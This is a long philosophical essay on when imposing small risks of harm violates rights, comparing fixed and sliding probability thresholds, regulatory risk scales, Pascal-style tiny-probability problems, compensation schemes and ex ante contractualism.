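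Two of Smith's cases raise further problems for this reply. In one, a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, yet this is hardly better than playing for the thrill. In the other, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk of death on his neighbour. This is malicious, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, our sympathies would quickly shift to the man with the toaster.

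McCarthy raises a difficulty specific to defenders of a threshold who appeal to intentions. In the usual examples where intentions matter, the agent intends something the victim has a right against, such as her death. But if small risks infringe no rights, someone who intends to impose one does not intend anything of that kind. These defenders therefore have to explain why intentions matter when the risk is small.

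Another option is to make the right itself depend on intentions. Doody considers a "HI-brid Thesis", on which people have a right against acts that aim to put them at risk, however slightly, and also a right against high risks whatever the aim. This forbids the thrill-seeker's game and permits making toast. But Doody concedes that the thesis looks gerrymandered. It also forbids playing the game for a slice of toast only if the player counts as intending the risk as a means, and Smith doubts that the player does. Finally, it makes one person's rights depend on another person's plans. McKerlie, whom Doody quotes, thought that rights should constrain plans instead.

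Doody suggests that a right to be treated with respect might unify the two halves. Someone who plays roulette on a sleeper treats her as a plaything, and someone who exposes her to a high risk without good reason gives her interests too little weight. This is more plausible than simply combining the two halves, but on this view the disrespect wrongs her, and the probability is at most evidence of disrespect. There may then be no single threshold t. Smith prefers to keep the threshold and measure risk by how abnormal the harm would be, so roulette is a high risk with any number of revolvers.

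### The pond and the river

McCarthy's polluter considers dumping his chemical in the pond or the river because disposing of it safely would be rather expensive. In McCarthy's version, using the pond exposes one neighbour to a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Smith changes this to a one-in-1,000 risk of harm. With Smith's figures and a threshold of one in 500,000, using the pond imposes 500 times the permitted risk on the neighbour, while using the river imposes half the permitted risk on each of the million people downstream. Only using the pond infringes anyone's right, so the thesis implies that the river is the better choice if other things are equal.

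If the risks downstream are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.632

or about 63 percent (Smith's paper prints 64). The chance that the pond harms the neighbour is 0.1 percent.

Real risks from a polluted river would probably not be independent, since an unexpectedly strong dose would harm many people at once. In the extreme case, where the chemical harms either everyone or no one, the chance that it harms anybody is one in a million, much lower than for the pond. But the average number of victims is one in both versions of the river, compared with 0.001 for the pond, so the objection is stronger if it relies on that average. The problem also grows with the population. Someone who exposed each of 340 million Americans to a risk just under one in 500,000 would infringe no right against risk, but would harm nearly 680 people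 on average.

Holm responds that defenders of the thesis need not find this implication objectionable. Doody agrees that they would do best to accept it, and discusses a similar case in which someone with COVID-19 can either isolate at home, which puts her roommates at considerable risk, or take several buses to a remote cabin, which exposes many passengers to a very small risk. On this view, duties are owed to individuals and not to crowds, and no passenger faces more than a permitted risk. If exposing all of them were still wrong, that would violate agglomeration, the principle that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not the other is done, doing both is permissible.

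That argument works better for a series of brief encounters on buses than for the river. The polluter performs one act, and he cannot expose only some of the people downstream to the chemical. Agglomeration concerns combinations of separate acts, so someone can accept it and still condemn him. Without that argument, the defender has to accept that nobody downstream has a right against an act that will more likely than not harm one of them.

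Song would condemn the river option on other grounds, such as its greater expected harm. This is consistent with the thesis, but it means rights don't settle the choice. Smith asks why expected harm, once it has a moral role, should not decide every case and make the right unnecessary. He thinks it should not, because with enough revolvers, roulette could have a higher expected value than making toast.

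A defender of a fixed threshold could reply that rights and expected harm both matter, but would then have to say whether the people downstream may use force to stop the polluter. If they may, force can be permissible even when no right against risk is infringed. The fact that force is permissible against the roulette player would then be weaker evidence that the player infringes such a right.

### Adding a limit for the group

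Another solution is to add a second threshold, such as a rule that no act may have more than a one-in-100 chance of harming anyone at all. The river option would exceed that limit and the pond option would still infringe the neighbour's right, so the polluter would have to pay for safe disposal, which seems right.

But it is unclear whose right the second threshold would protect. McKerlie argued that only giving rights to groups could solve the problem of thinly spread risks. Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* explains that this conflicts with the individualism of rights theories. If the million people have a right that none of them has individually, we need to know who can waive it, and whether one person's refusal is enough to stop the other 999,999 from waiving it. We also need to know whom the polluter should compensate if nobody falls ill. A defender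 could avoid these questions by saying that the second threshold sets a duty that corresponds to nobody's right, but then the wrong done to the people downstream would not violate their rights, just as on Song's reply.

A group limit can also bring back a form of paralysis. US driving causes roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so a delivery company whose vans cover that distance in a year should expect to cause about one death, as many as the river pollution. If the limit applies to the company's whole year of driving, it forbids the deliveries as well as the pollution, unless the company can justify exceeding it by the benefits of delivery or by the fact that other people's vans endanger its owners too.

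Another drawback of limiting the chance that anyone is harmed is that it would allow the version of the river case in which the chemical harms either all million people or none of them, since the chance of any harm is then only one in a million. A limit on the average number of victims would forbid both versions, but it would no longer depend on probability alone.

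## A limit that falls as the possible harm grows

The obvious way to avoid treating minor and serious harms alike is to lower the threshold as the possible harm grows, so that people may impose a fairly high risk of a bruise but only a very low risk of death. Robert Nozick considered this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but he doubted that a theory of natural rights could make it work.

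### Nozick's sliding cutoff

Nozick pictured a single value, the same for all acts, that marks where rights violations begin. Call it k. An act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to her is at least k. If the act threatens her with one harm of size H, the cutoff probability is therefore

t = k/H

and a harm ten times as bad has a cutoff ten times lower. Suppose k is 1, a broken arm has size 100 and death has size 100,000. The cutoff is then one in 100 for a broken arm and one in 100,000 for death.

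If an act threatens several harms, we add up their expected values. This removes Doody's difficulty with the four outcomes of an infection, because the total expected harm is the same however finely we divide the outcomes. The sliding cutoff doesn't help with Smith's 100,000 revolvers, because roulette and toast both threaten death and so have the same cutoff.

Choosing k is harder. Nozick considered setting it at the size of the smallest harm that violates a person's rights when it is certain to happen. But the natural-rights tradition, to which he belonged, holds that stealing even "a penny or a pin or anything" violates the owner's rights, so there is no smallest harm.

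To see how much trouble this causes, suppose, crudely, that being killed is as bad as losing $10 million. If stealing a penny violates rights, k can be at most one cent, and the cutoff for death is at most

0.01 ÷ 10,000,000 = one in a billion

McCarthy's Sunday drive imposes a one-in-a-million risk on Jones, which is a thousand times this limit. If stealing a pin worth a hundredth of a cent also violates rights, the limit drops to one in 100 billion, and a driver may not pass even one pedestrian on a busy street. The limit approaches zero as the thefts become more trivial, and the problem of paralysis returns.

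A defender could reply that a thief wrongs the owner by taking her property, however little this harms her, so we shouldn't use thefts to find k. But this reply doesn't cover people who knowingly break a pin without stealing it.

### Multiplying seriousness by probability

Nozick's proposal belongs to a family of views that Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, calls the multiplicative model. On these views, whether an act is right depends on the probability of each relevant possibility multiplied by some value. That value could be an amount of harm or the seriousness of a wrong, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, in which case the probability cutoff would be lower for more serious wrongs. Tenenbaum rejects the whole family, but he finds varying thresholds much more plausible than a single threshold for all duties.

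Lazar defends a view of this kind in *Duty and Doubt*. He writes for deontologists, who believe in constraints and think that people need not always do what would have the best results. The most familiar argument for multiplying is that it produces the most value in the long run. Deontologists can't use this argument, because they don't think morality is only about producing value. Lazar argues that they should multiply anyway, on the assumptions that we can compare the reasons for and against an act and that a reason counts in proportion to the probability that it applies.

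He supports the first assumption with an example in which you can stop parliament from opening a national park to mining only by setting off an explosive that might kill an innocent person. If nobody can compare the park's beauty with the wrong of killing, then nobody can say that the park outweighs even a minute risk of killing. Anyone who could say so could raise the risk step by step until it balanced the park, and would then have compared the two. Since nearly every choice carries some small chance of involving considerations that can't be compared, we could then almost never choose rationally.

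For the second assumption, Lazar points out that probability and seriousness are multiplied together, so adjusting the seriousness could give us any verdict that adjusting the probability could. Because probabilities reflect the evidence, he thinks we should adjust them only for reasons to do with evidence, and that moral considerations belong in the measure of seriousness.

In an example from *Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017), Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the probability that someone was inside was 0.01. In the other, it was 0.8, because she had heard a voice that might have been a television. Lazar thinks the killing is a graver wrong in the second version because Allie shows Bruce more disrespect, roughly in proportion to the risk she was willing to take. That is a moral reason, so on his view it makes the wrong more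 serious but doesn't change the probability.

Allie's choice also reveals how much she values a life. If the demolition is worth B and not killing an innocent person is worth V, going ahead at a probability of 0.8 makes sense only if B is at least 0.8V, so she treats a life as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. At 0.01 she might value it at up to 100 times the profit. We can turn this around to get a limit. Someone who weighs only these two things should go ahead only if the probability is no higher than

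B/V

If the harm V is a million times the benefit B, the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Like Nozick's limit, this one falls as the harm grows, but it also rises with the benefit, so we don't have to find k. Instead, we must decide how many times worse a killing is than a lost profit, which is not much easier.

Lazar's rule permits the act with the highest total, as well as any act for which every better alternative would place an unreasonable burden on the agent. He also lets an agent's reason not to kill outweigh her reason to prevent other people from killing.

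Even absolutists can use the method. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the value of saving lives approaches 100 but never exceeds it, however many lives are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough can justify an act with a risk of doing so of up to 100/1,000, or 10 percent. For a worse wrong with a value of −10,000, the limit would be 1 percent. This absolutist calculates the threshold t that Huemer's had to choose, but someone still has to supply the values.

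### Differences in kind

Tenenbaum agrees that probability can matter. In one of his examples, a truck driver can reach the next town quickly by crossing farmland, but children play there and he would not see them from his cab. He may not cross to sell wheat. The case against crossing is even stronger during the school holidays, when more children are about. But if the town is starving, the truck carries food, and it is harvest time, when the children have to stay away, he should probably drive across.

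Tenenbaum thinks the difference between these cases depends on the kind of act, not on whether the product of probability and seriousness crosses a line. For many deontologists, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, such as killing, endangering someone, or imposing a trivial risk. Endangering someone may be disrespectful even though nobody owes her a guarantee of safety. On this view, raising the probability of harm can turn one kind of act into another, but the act is wrong because of the kind of act it is.

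In Tenenbaum's best example, he is a mediocre driver and a terrible shot, so he might be more likely to kill someone by driving them home than by firing at them a few times from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering them, even if he would do either just to make his baby laugh. The possible harm is the same and the shooting may be less likely to cause it, so multiplying harm by probability cannot explain why the shooting is worse. Smith makes a similar point about low-risk roulette.

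Lazar could answer by giving the shooting a higher seriousness because it is more disrespectful. Tenenbaum anticipates such replies. He says that with enough ingenuity somebody could find a function that matches almost any set of verdicts, but the more complicated it gets, the less likely it is to explain them. This is their real disagreement. If the seriousness has to change whenever the kind of act changes, the multiplication may record a judgement we reached in another way.

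Cases in which only the harm grows are harder for Tenenbaum. Suppose you charge children $20 to pet your llama, which you know does not spit. Laura would be upset if it did, but you may still let her pet it. Then you learn that she is so allergic to llama saliva that a single spit would leave her in agony for life. You should probably now turn her away, even though the llama is no more likely to spit than before, as a limit that falls with the harm would imply.

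Tenenbaum replies that with so much at stake, you may no longer *know* that Larry won't spit, so letting Laura pet him now counts as endangering a child for profit. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge can depend on the stakes. And if knowing that someone is safe takes more evidence when the possible harm is greater, then this reply still relies on a sliding limit but doesn't give it a number.

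### How badly, and how many

Harm can grow by becoming worse for one person or by affecting more people. Nozick's formula covers only the first, since he defined k in terms of the expected harm *to her*. For most purposes, death is the greatest harm one person can suffer. A few fates, such as Laura's lifelong agony, may be worse, but not millions of times worse. So once an act threatens someone's life, Nozick's cutoff for her has fallen about as far as it can, and it falls no further if the act threatens a whole continent.

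To lower the limit further, we have to add up harms to different people, which many rights theorists resist. Lazar notes that deontologists are typically sceptical about making a few people bear heavy burdens to give small benefits to many. Many deontologists think that no number of headaches could outweigh a life.

Adding up deaths is less controversial than adding up headaches. Tenenbaum assumes that we should save three people rather than one, though he notes that the philosopher John Taurek denied this. But someone who accepts that numbers matter in a rescue may still insist that rights belong to individuals. The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed that deontologists apply a probability threshold to each person separately, because Jane and Barry together are not an additional person with a separate claim.

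Tenenbaum responds by comparing two cases. In the first, he may drive his personal trainer to a shop for new running shoes, even if this gives the trainer a one-in-seven-billion chance of dying. In the second, driving the car will release a virus that travels around the world until it finds and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's chance of dying is again about one in seven billion, but someone will almost certainly die, and surely he may not drive. If that is right, a limit on individual risk is not enough, and the polluted river was not an unusual exception.

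### When everyone shares the same fate

The virus and the river make individual risk look small by spreading one or a few deaths over an enormous population. A single event that would kill everyone is different. If the event has probability q and would kill a fraction f of the people exposed, the risk to each of them, if all are equally exposed, is

q × f

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, f is 1 and each person's risk of death is q. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. Each of them faces a one-in-100,000 risk, five times the one-in-500,000 threshold that Smith used for illustration. Under the fixed threshold in the previous section, the experiment therefore infringes everyone's rights. This conclusion doesn't require adding harms together or giving rights to groups.

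Even a theory that doesn't add up harms can condemn a small chance of universal death. Someone who believes that rights belong strictly to individuals has as much reason to object as she would if a neighbour proposed to put the same risk on her alone.

However, the individual threshold does not depend on how many people would die together. It allows a one-in-600,000 chance of sinking a lifeboat with ten people aboard and the same chance of killing everyone alive. The expected number of deaths is about 0.00002 in the first case and about 13,000 in the second. Justifying a stricter limit for the second risk requires counting the people at risk or appealing to something besides the individual risks, such as the loss of all future generations.

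### Scaled limits in practice

Safety regulators already use limits that fall as the harm grows. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration classifies system failures by their effects and sets a maximum probability for each failure per hour of flight. A "major" failure, which might cause some injuries, should have a probability of at most one in 100,000. The limit is one in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of people, and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" failure, which would typically destroy the aircraft. The limit therefore falls a hundredfold from each of these classes to the next. "Catastrophic" is the most severe class, so the limit is the same for a jet with 100 passengers as for one with 500.

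Dam safety guidelines set a lower probability of failure the more people the failure would kill. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states, uses a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths per dam per year. That corresponds to an annual probability of one in 100,000 for a failure that would kill 100 people, and one in a million for a failure that would kill 1,000. The guideline is Nozick's formula with k set at 0.001 deaths, except that it adds up the deaths of different people. For failures that would kill fewer than ten people, a separate guideline, an annual failure probability of one in 10,000, is stricter.

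The Netherlands uses a steeper scale for accidents at sites that handle dangerous substances. Officiële bekendmakingen (2023), the Dutch official gazette, defines societal risk as the chance that one accident kills a group of 10 or more people. The traditional guide value for such sites falls with the square of the number of deaths. It is one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, one in 10 million for at least 100, and one in a billion for at least 1,000. One accident that kills 100 people thus counts as much as a hundred accidents that kill 10 each, although the hundred accidents kill ten times as many people in total.

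Neither of these scales is a simple ban. According to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (2024), a guide for local officials, a municipality whose building plan would exceed the Dutch guide value must consider other locations, lower-risk designs and extra protection. It may then approve the plan if it explains why it rejected any of these options and describes the remaining risk. Dutch limits on individual risk are firmer and prohibit new homes and schools where an unprotected person would face more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in such an accident.

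A report for the former Dutch environment ministry, Ministerie van VROM, repeats a complaint by two advisory councils that societal risk is hard for administrators to use and for many people to understand, partly because it is a curve rather than a single number and cannot be drawn as a line on a map.

### The same rules at eight billion deaths

The American and Dutch scales both start from 0.001, so they are easy to extend. The table divides 0.001 by the number of deaths for the linear rule and by the square of that number for the squared rule. No regulator designed either rule for the deaths of everyone alive, so the last row is only an illustration.

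| Deaths in one event | Linear rule, per year | Squared rule, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² |

A fixed individual limit of one in a million a year would allow a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody, because each person's risk would still be one in a million. The linear rule is eight million times stricter. It would allow such a catastrophe on average once in eight trillion years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. No test or safety record could show that a new technology meets this standard. But the choice of rule matters only for hazards that are already very improbable. A chance of several percent, which some experts give for a catastrophe from AI, exceeds all three limits.

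The squared rule also needs more defence than the linear one. Suppose one factory near a city of a million people is certain to kill exactly one resident, chosen at random, while another has a one-in-1.1-million chance of killing all of them. Every resident is slightly safer with the second factory, and it kills fewer people on average (0.91 instead of 1). Yet under the squared rule, which multiplies the probability by the square of the deaths, the second factory is about 909,000 times worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a choice with the same structure, between a sure benefit for one random person and a small chance of a greater benefit for everyone, where the gamble is better from each person's point of view.

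So the squared rule can forbid something that every affected person has reason to prefer. Its defenders must point to losses that don't show up in anyone's individual risk of death. Such losses may exist, since a disaster that kills a whole city also destroys its institutions and leaves nobody to look after the injured or rebuild. It is less clear why these losses should grow with the square of the number of deaths.

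### Minute chances of vast harm

If the limit keeps falling as the harm grows, a sufficiently terrible outcome can make any act impermissible, however improbable the outcome is. If only people alive today count, the linear rule's limit falls no lower than one in eight trillion. But once future people count, the possible harm has no obvious maximum. Consider a version of Pascal's Mugging with a threatened harm instead of a promised benefit. Someone says that pressing the lever of a toaster has a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that prevents 10⁵⁰ good lives. Nobody can prove her wrong, and if preventing a life counts the same as a death, the expected harm is ten billion deaths. Leaving the lever alone presumably carries some minute chance of a similar disaster too, so whether to press it would depend on which of two minute probabilities was larger.

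Refusing to follow expected value this far means turning down at least one trade that looks worth making, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

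Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to rank uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which means it implies that we should give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough one. It may be timid, which means it implies that someone may sometimes refuse a trade, however much larger the prize, to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning. Or it may be intransitive, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

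The same argument works for harms. One certain death seems better than a 99.9 percent chance of ten deaths, which seems better than a slightly lower chance of 100 deaths. If we continue, we have to accept a certain death to avoid a tiny chance of an unimaginable number of deaths. Anyone who stops along the way must at some point prefer a vastly greater harm because it is slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for harms than for benefits, since additional years of suffering do not seem to get less bad as they accumulate.

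A defender of the sliding limit can reply that the limit should stop falling at some point. For instance, the linear rule could apply up to a million deaths, with the limit staying at one in a billion a year for anything worse. The rule would then not forbid making toast because of imaginary disasters. When everyone would live or die together, the limit would still be a thousand times stricter than a one-in-a-million limit on individual risk.

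Such a cap is timid, though, as a way of ranking risks. Suppose an official must choose between a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people and a 1.01-in-a-billion chance of killing a million. If all harms beyond a million deaths count the same, she should endanger the eight billion, although that kills about 7,900 times as many people on average. A smoother cap, with each extra death counting a little less than the one before, has the same problem at larger numbers.

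Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a cap has odd results even when the probabilities are low to begin with. A timid theory might say that a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving some vast number. But suppose we change the first option so that, if the 10 percent chance comes up, the rescue saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people otherwise. That is clearly an improvement. The next change multiplies the larger figure by ten again and lowers the smaller one to 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the smaller figure is zero, which leaves a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If each change is an improvement, this final option is better than the original one, and the theory is wrong.

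Another problem is that if the total amount of good or bad in the universe has a maximum, how much it matters to rescue people here may depend on how many people lived well or badly in distant galaxies long ago.

These objections are weaker against a capped limit than against a capped ranking, because a limit only separates the risks that nothing can justify from those that need a justification. An official can hold that no catastrophe is forbidden outright if its probability is below one in a billion a year, and still prefer endangering a million people to endangering eight billion. But to compare those two risks, she needs a measure that keeps increasing beyond the cap. If the measure never levels off, remote possibilities can dominate her choices among the permitted acts. If it eventually levels off, she will again treat the death of everyone as hardly worse than some smaller disaster.

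## Weighing every risk instead of drawing a line

An official who caps the sliding limit still has to weigh the permitted risks against one another. Some philosophers would drop the line and rely on weighing alone, asking of every risk, however small, whether there is good enough reason to impose it. They disagree about what makes a reason good enough and what the people at risk should get in return.

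### What a drive has to be worth

On the Risk Thesis, every risk of harm infringes a right of the person who bears it. McCarthy combines this with an idea of Thomson's, that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. To find the burden, he multiplies the harm by its probability, as Nozick did for his cutoff. If B is the good, p the probability and H the harm, the act is permissible when

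B > m × p × H

where m is the number of times by which the good must exceed the burden. McCarthy doesn't give a value for m, but thinks the good must be greater than the burden and probably much greater.

Suppose again that death is as bad as losing $10 million, and let m be 10. A ten-mile trip has about a one-in-22-billion chance of killing a given pedestrian on a busy street, which is a burden of a twentieth of a cent. For all bystanders together, the chance is one in 44 million and the burden is about 23 cents. McCarthy is inclined to let the rights of many people add up, so the trip should be worth at least ten times that, or $2.30, to somebody. Most trips are. If speeding would triple the danger and save two minutes, it would add about 45 cents to the burden, so the time saved would have to be worth $4.50. Two minutes are rarely worth that much, unless the car is carrying someone who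 is critically injured.

McCarthy calls the Sunday drive in his own example clearly permissible, but it imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones. That risk is a burden of $10, so if m is 10, the pleasure of the drive would have to be worth $100. Either m is smaller than 10, or he has made the drive much more dangerous than real ones.

The weights need not be sums of money. Kenneth Simons, writing about negligence, argues that people ordinarily judge risks by balancing a wider range of values than a utilitarian would count, while still considering the cost of precautions.

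### Can a wish for toast outweigh a right?

Critics say this trivialises rights. Many philosophers describe rights as trumps, which means at least that some reasons for an act can never outweigh a right. Smith assumes that mere pleasure is one of these reasons, in which case a wish for toast can't justify infringing anyone's rights.

McCarthy discusses a related worry, that people will respect rights less if trivial infringements are everywhere. He suspects that we take risks too lightly, especially small risks to very large numbers of people, and that the Risk Thesis might correct this. He suggests that if anything weakens respect for rights in public debate, it is the habit of claiming a great many and treating each as absolute. Philosophers can use the thesis to explain what is permissible without recommending that people accuse each other of trivial infringements.

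These replies concern people's attitudes, whereas Smith's objection is about what a right is. McCarthy's way of measuring burdens suggests a better answer. On the figures above, a one-in-five-billion chance of death is as much of a burden as losing a fifth of a cent. If stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, then rights already protect people against sure losses of about that size. A walker might step onto the edge of a stranger's unfenced lawn for a better view of a rainbow and bend a few blades of grass. If he may do this, a small pleasure can justify a small enough infringement, and Smith's premise holds only for more serious infringements. Smith could reply that the owner's right doesn't extend to a few bent blades of grass, but then he has to say how much damage it takes to infringe the right.

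McCarthy still calls this a right, even though the benefit of making toast can outweigh it, because it has other effects. Anyone about to impose a risk should first seek consent, unless asking would be unduly onerous, as it usually is when a tiny risk falls on many people. If a man's toaster burns down his neighbour's house, he owes her compensation, which is harder to explain if so small a risk infringed no right. But she may not use force to stop him making toast, because McCarthy allows force only against impermissible infringements. To handle low-risk roulette, McCarthy has to supplement the thesis by appealing to the player's intentions.

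### Paying the injured or paying everyone at risk

Nozick listed three ways to treat an act that might cross someone's boundaries, that is, infringe her rights:

1. Prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if nothing goes wrong.
2. Permit it if the agent compensates the people whose boundaries it actually crosses.
3. Permit it if the agent compensates everyone who runs the risk, whether or not anything happens to them.

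Prohibition can be hard on people who would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without an accident. Nozick thought that people who forbid this man to drive for their own safety should compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. But he thought nobody has to compensate a would-be Russian roulette player, who loses no normal part of life.

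For financial losses, compensation paid in advance for bearing a risk can be worth the same as compensation paid only if the loss occurs. Someone who faces a one-in-ten risk of losing $100 could receive $10 now or a guarantee of $100 if the loss occurs. McCarthy prefers the guarantee for most risks. With a one-in-10,000 risk, it requires one payment for every 10,000 that paying in advance would require. The people an activity has injured are also easier to find than everyone it might have injured, and nobody has to work out the probability.

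This scheme works less well when the harm is death. McCarthy argues that the guarantee fully compensates a person because she ends up no worse off whatever happens. That is true only if money can make up for the harm, and it can't if she is dead. Payments to her family or to a favourite charity may do some good, but not to her. Nozick thought that the next best option might be to pay everyone at risk. Alternatively, each person could sell the right to her posthumous payment to a company while she is alive. If the payment is $10 million and the risk is one in a million, the company would give her at most $10, and she would receive nothing more if the accident killed her. Paying in advance also requires somebody to estimate the probability, so for the gravest harms the guarantee loses its main convenience, which is that nobody has to make that estimate.

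Either kind of compensation also requires that the agent can pay. At $10 million per death, an accident that killed a million people would create a debt of $10 trillion. Nozick asked whether people without enough money or insurance may take such risks. He saw that forbidding them would greatly restrict freedom, but he also asked why others should bear the losses that result from that freedom.

### Trading risks with one another

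The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people can compensate each other for the risks they impose by accepting risks in return. As Nozick reports his view, people would agree to a system that lets them impose "normal" risks of death on each other, because they would prefer it to one that forbids all such risks. Each person gains the freedom to pursue her own ends in somewhat dangerous ways and gives everyone else the same freedom. The risks she bears are no worse than those she would accept for her own purposes.

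This explains why drivers need not pay each other for the risks they impose. But people don't contribute equally to the pool. At the average rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has about a one-in-44,000 chance of killing a bystander each year, while a neighbour who never drives shares the danger without adding to it. Nozick gave the example of a child who dies in an accident. She has had no benefit comparable to the driver's, and it doesn't help her that every adult once ran the same risk. Nozick thought explicit payments would be fairer, but that the pool might be more practical because payments would be costly to arrange.

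In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) tries to make the exchange fair. He begins with a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that other considerations can override. He denies that a greater total benefit is enough to override it. Suppose a chemical plant has a gas leak. Its managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. That refusal would cause about nine more deaths on average, and the neighbours might call it unfair to them. But the example does show that comparing total expected deaths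 leaves out who bears the risk.

Hansson then considers requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it. This would forbid nearly all traffic, since he gains nothing from most strangers' driving in Stockholm. So he lets people exchange risks, even risks of different kinds. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone near another factory bears a risk for a product you do use. But mutual advantage isn't enough, because a society might give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. In what he calls a preliminary proposal, Hansson therefore requires the social system through which people exchange risks to leave each exposed person better off and give her a fair share of the benefits.

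The result of Hansson's test depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a factory saves $1,000 by leaving out a filter, which slightly endangers its neighbours. If the system is modern industry, transport and medicine taken together, the neighbours still gain from it, so leaving out the filter seems acceptable. If each risk has to benefit them separately, ordinary driving is ruled out again. Hansson could instead apply the test to general rules. A rule that requires cheap filters is better for almost everyone than a rule that doesn't, even though some factories would prefer not to have it.

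### A vaccine for a million children

Contractualists also look for rules that everyone has reason to accept. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so we compare the strongest individual complaints and do not add up weaker ones.

Scanlon's original theory relied on the complaints people have after the event. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argued for ex ante contractualism, which discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) presents Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines. The table uses Rüger's scale, on which full health is worth 10, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. A burden is the distance from full health.

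| Vaccine | What it does | Largest burden on any child, ex ante | Largest burden on any child, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but each has one paralysed leg | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Gives each child a separate 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 | Gives 999,000 children full health, but cannot save 1,000 children whose names we know | 10 | 10 |

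Ex ante contractualism implies that we should choose vaccine 2. Vaccine 1 gives Ann, one of the children, a life worth 8, while vaccine 2 gives her a prospect worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and so would every other child's guardian. If we choose it, then whatever happens, we can tell each child that we did what was best for her on the evidence we had, which we could not say to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 leaves to die.

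The result depends heavily on the scale. If a life with one paralysed leg is worth only 8, Ann's guardian should accept any risk of death below 20 percent to avoid the paralysis. With a risk of 19 percent, about 190,000 children would die. Hardly any parent would agree to that, which suggests that the life is worth much more than 8. If it were worth 9.9, the limit would be 1 percent, and vaccine 2 would still be the better choice.

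### The complaint of the child who dies

Defenders of the ex post view object that we know vaccine 2 will kill some children, even though we don't know which ones. About 1,000 will die, and the chance that none will is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Each child who dies loses far more than a leg. On this view, we should give those children's complaints full weight now and choose vaccine 1.

Rüger adds that discounting makes too much depend on whether we know who will die. Suppose we have tested all the children for the gene that makes vaccine 3 useless, but a computer failure destroys the list of results. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9 percent chance of full health, so ex ante contractualism permits vaccine 3, even though losing the list doesn't change which children will die.

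In another of his examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one each, and reinforced 25 of the boxes. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which will leave those hostages with permanent but fairly minor injuries, at 9.5 on the scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would say you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage's expected value is 25/26 × 10 = 9.62, and if he shoots at the others, it is 9.52. Ex ante contractualism therefore requires you to let the hostage in the weak box die.

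With fewer than 20 other hostages, the calculation would favour saving that person. Rüger objects that the number of minor injuries then determines whether someone lives, which contractualism was supposed to prevent. This is a serious problem for Frick's view. But Rüger grants that the hostages, if asked, would all want you to choose the weak box. Anyone who refuses overrules them all, including the person she is trying to protect.

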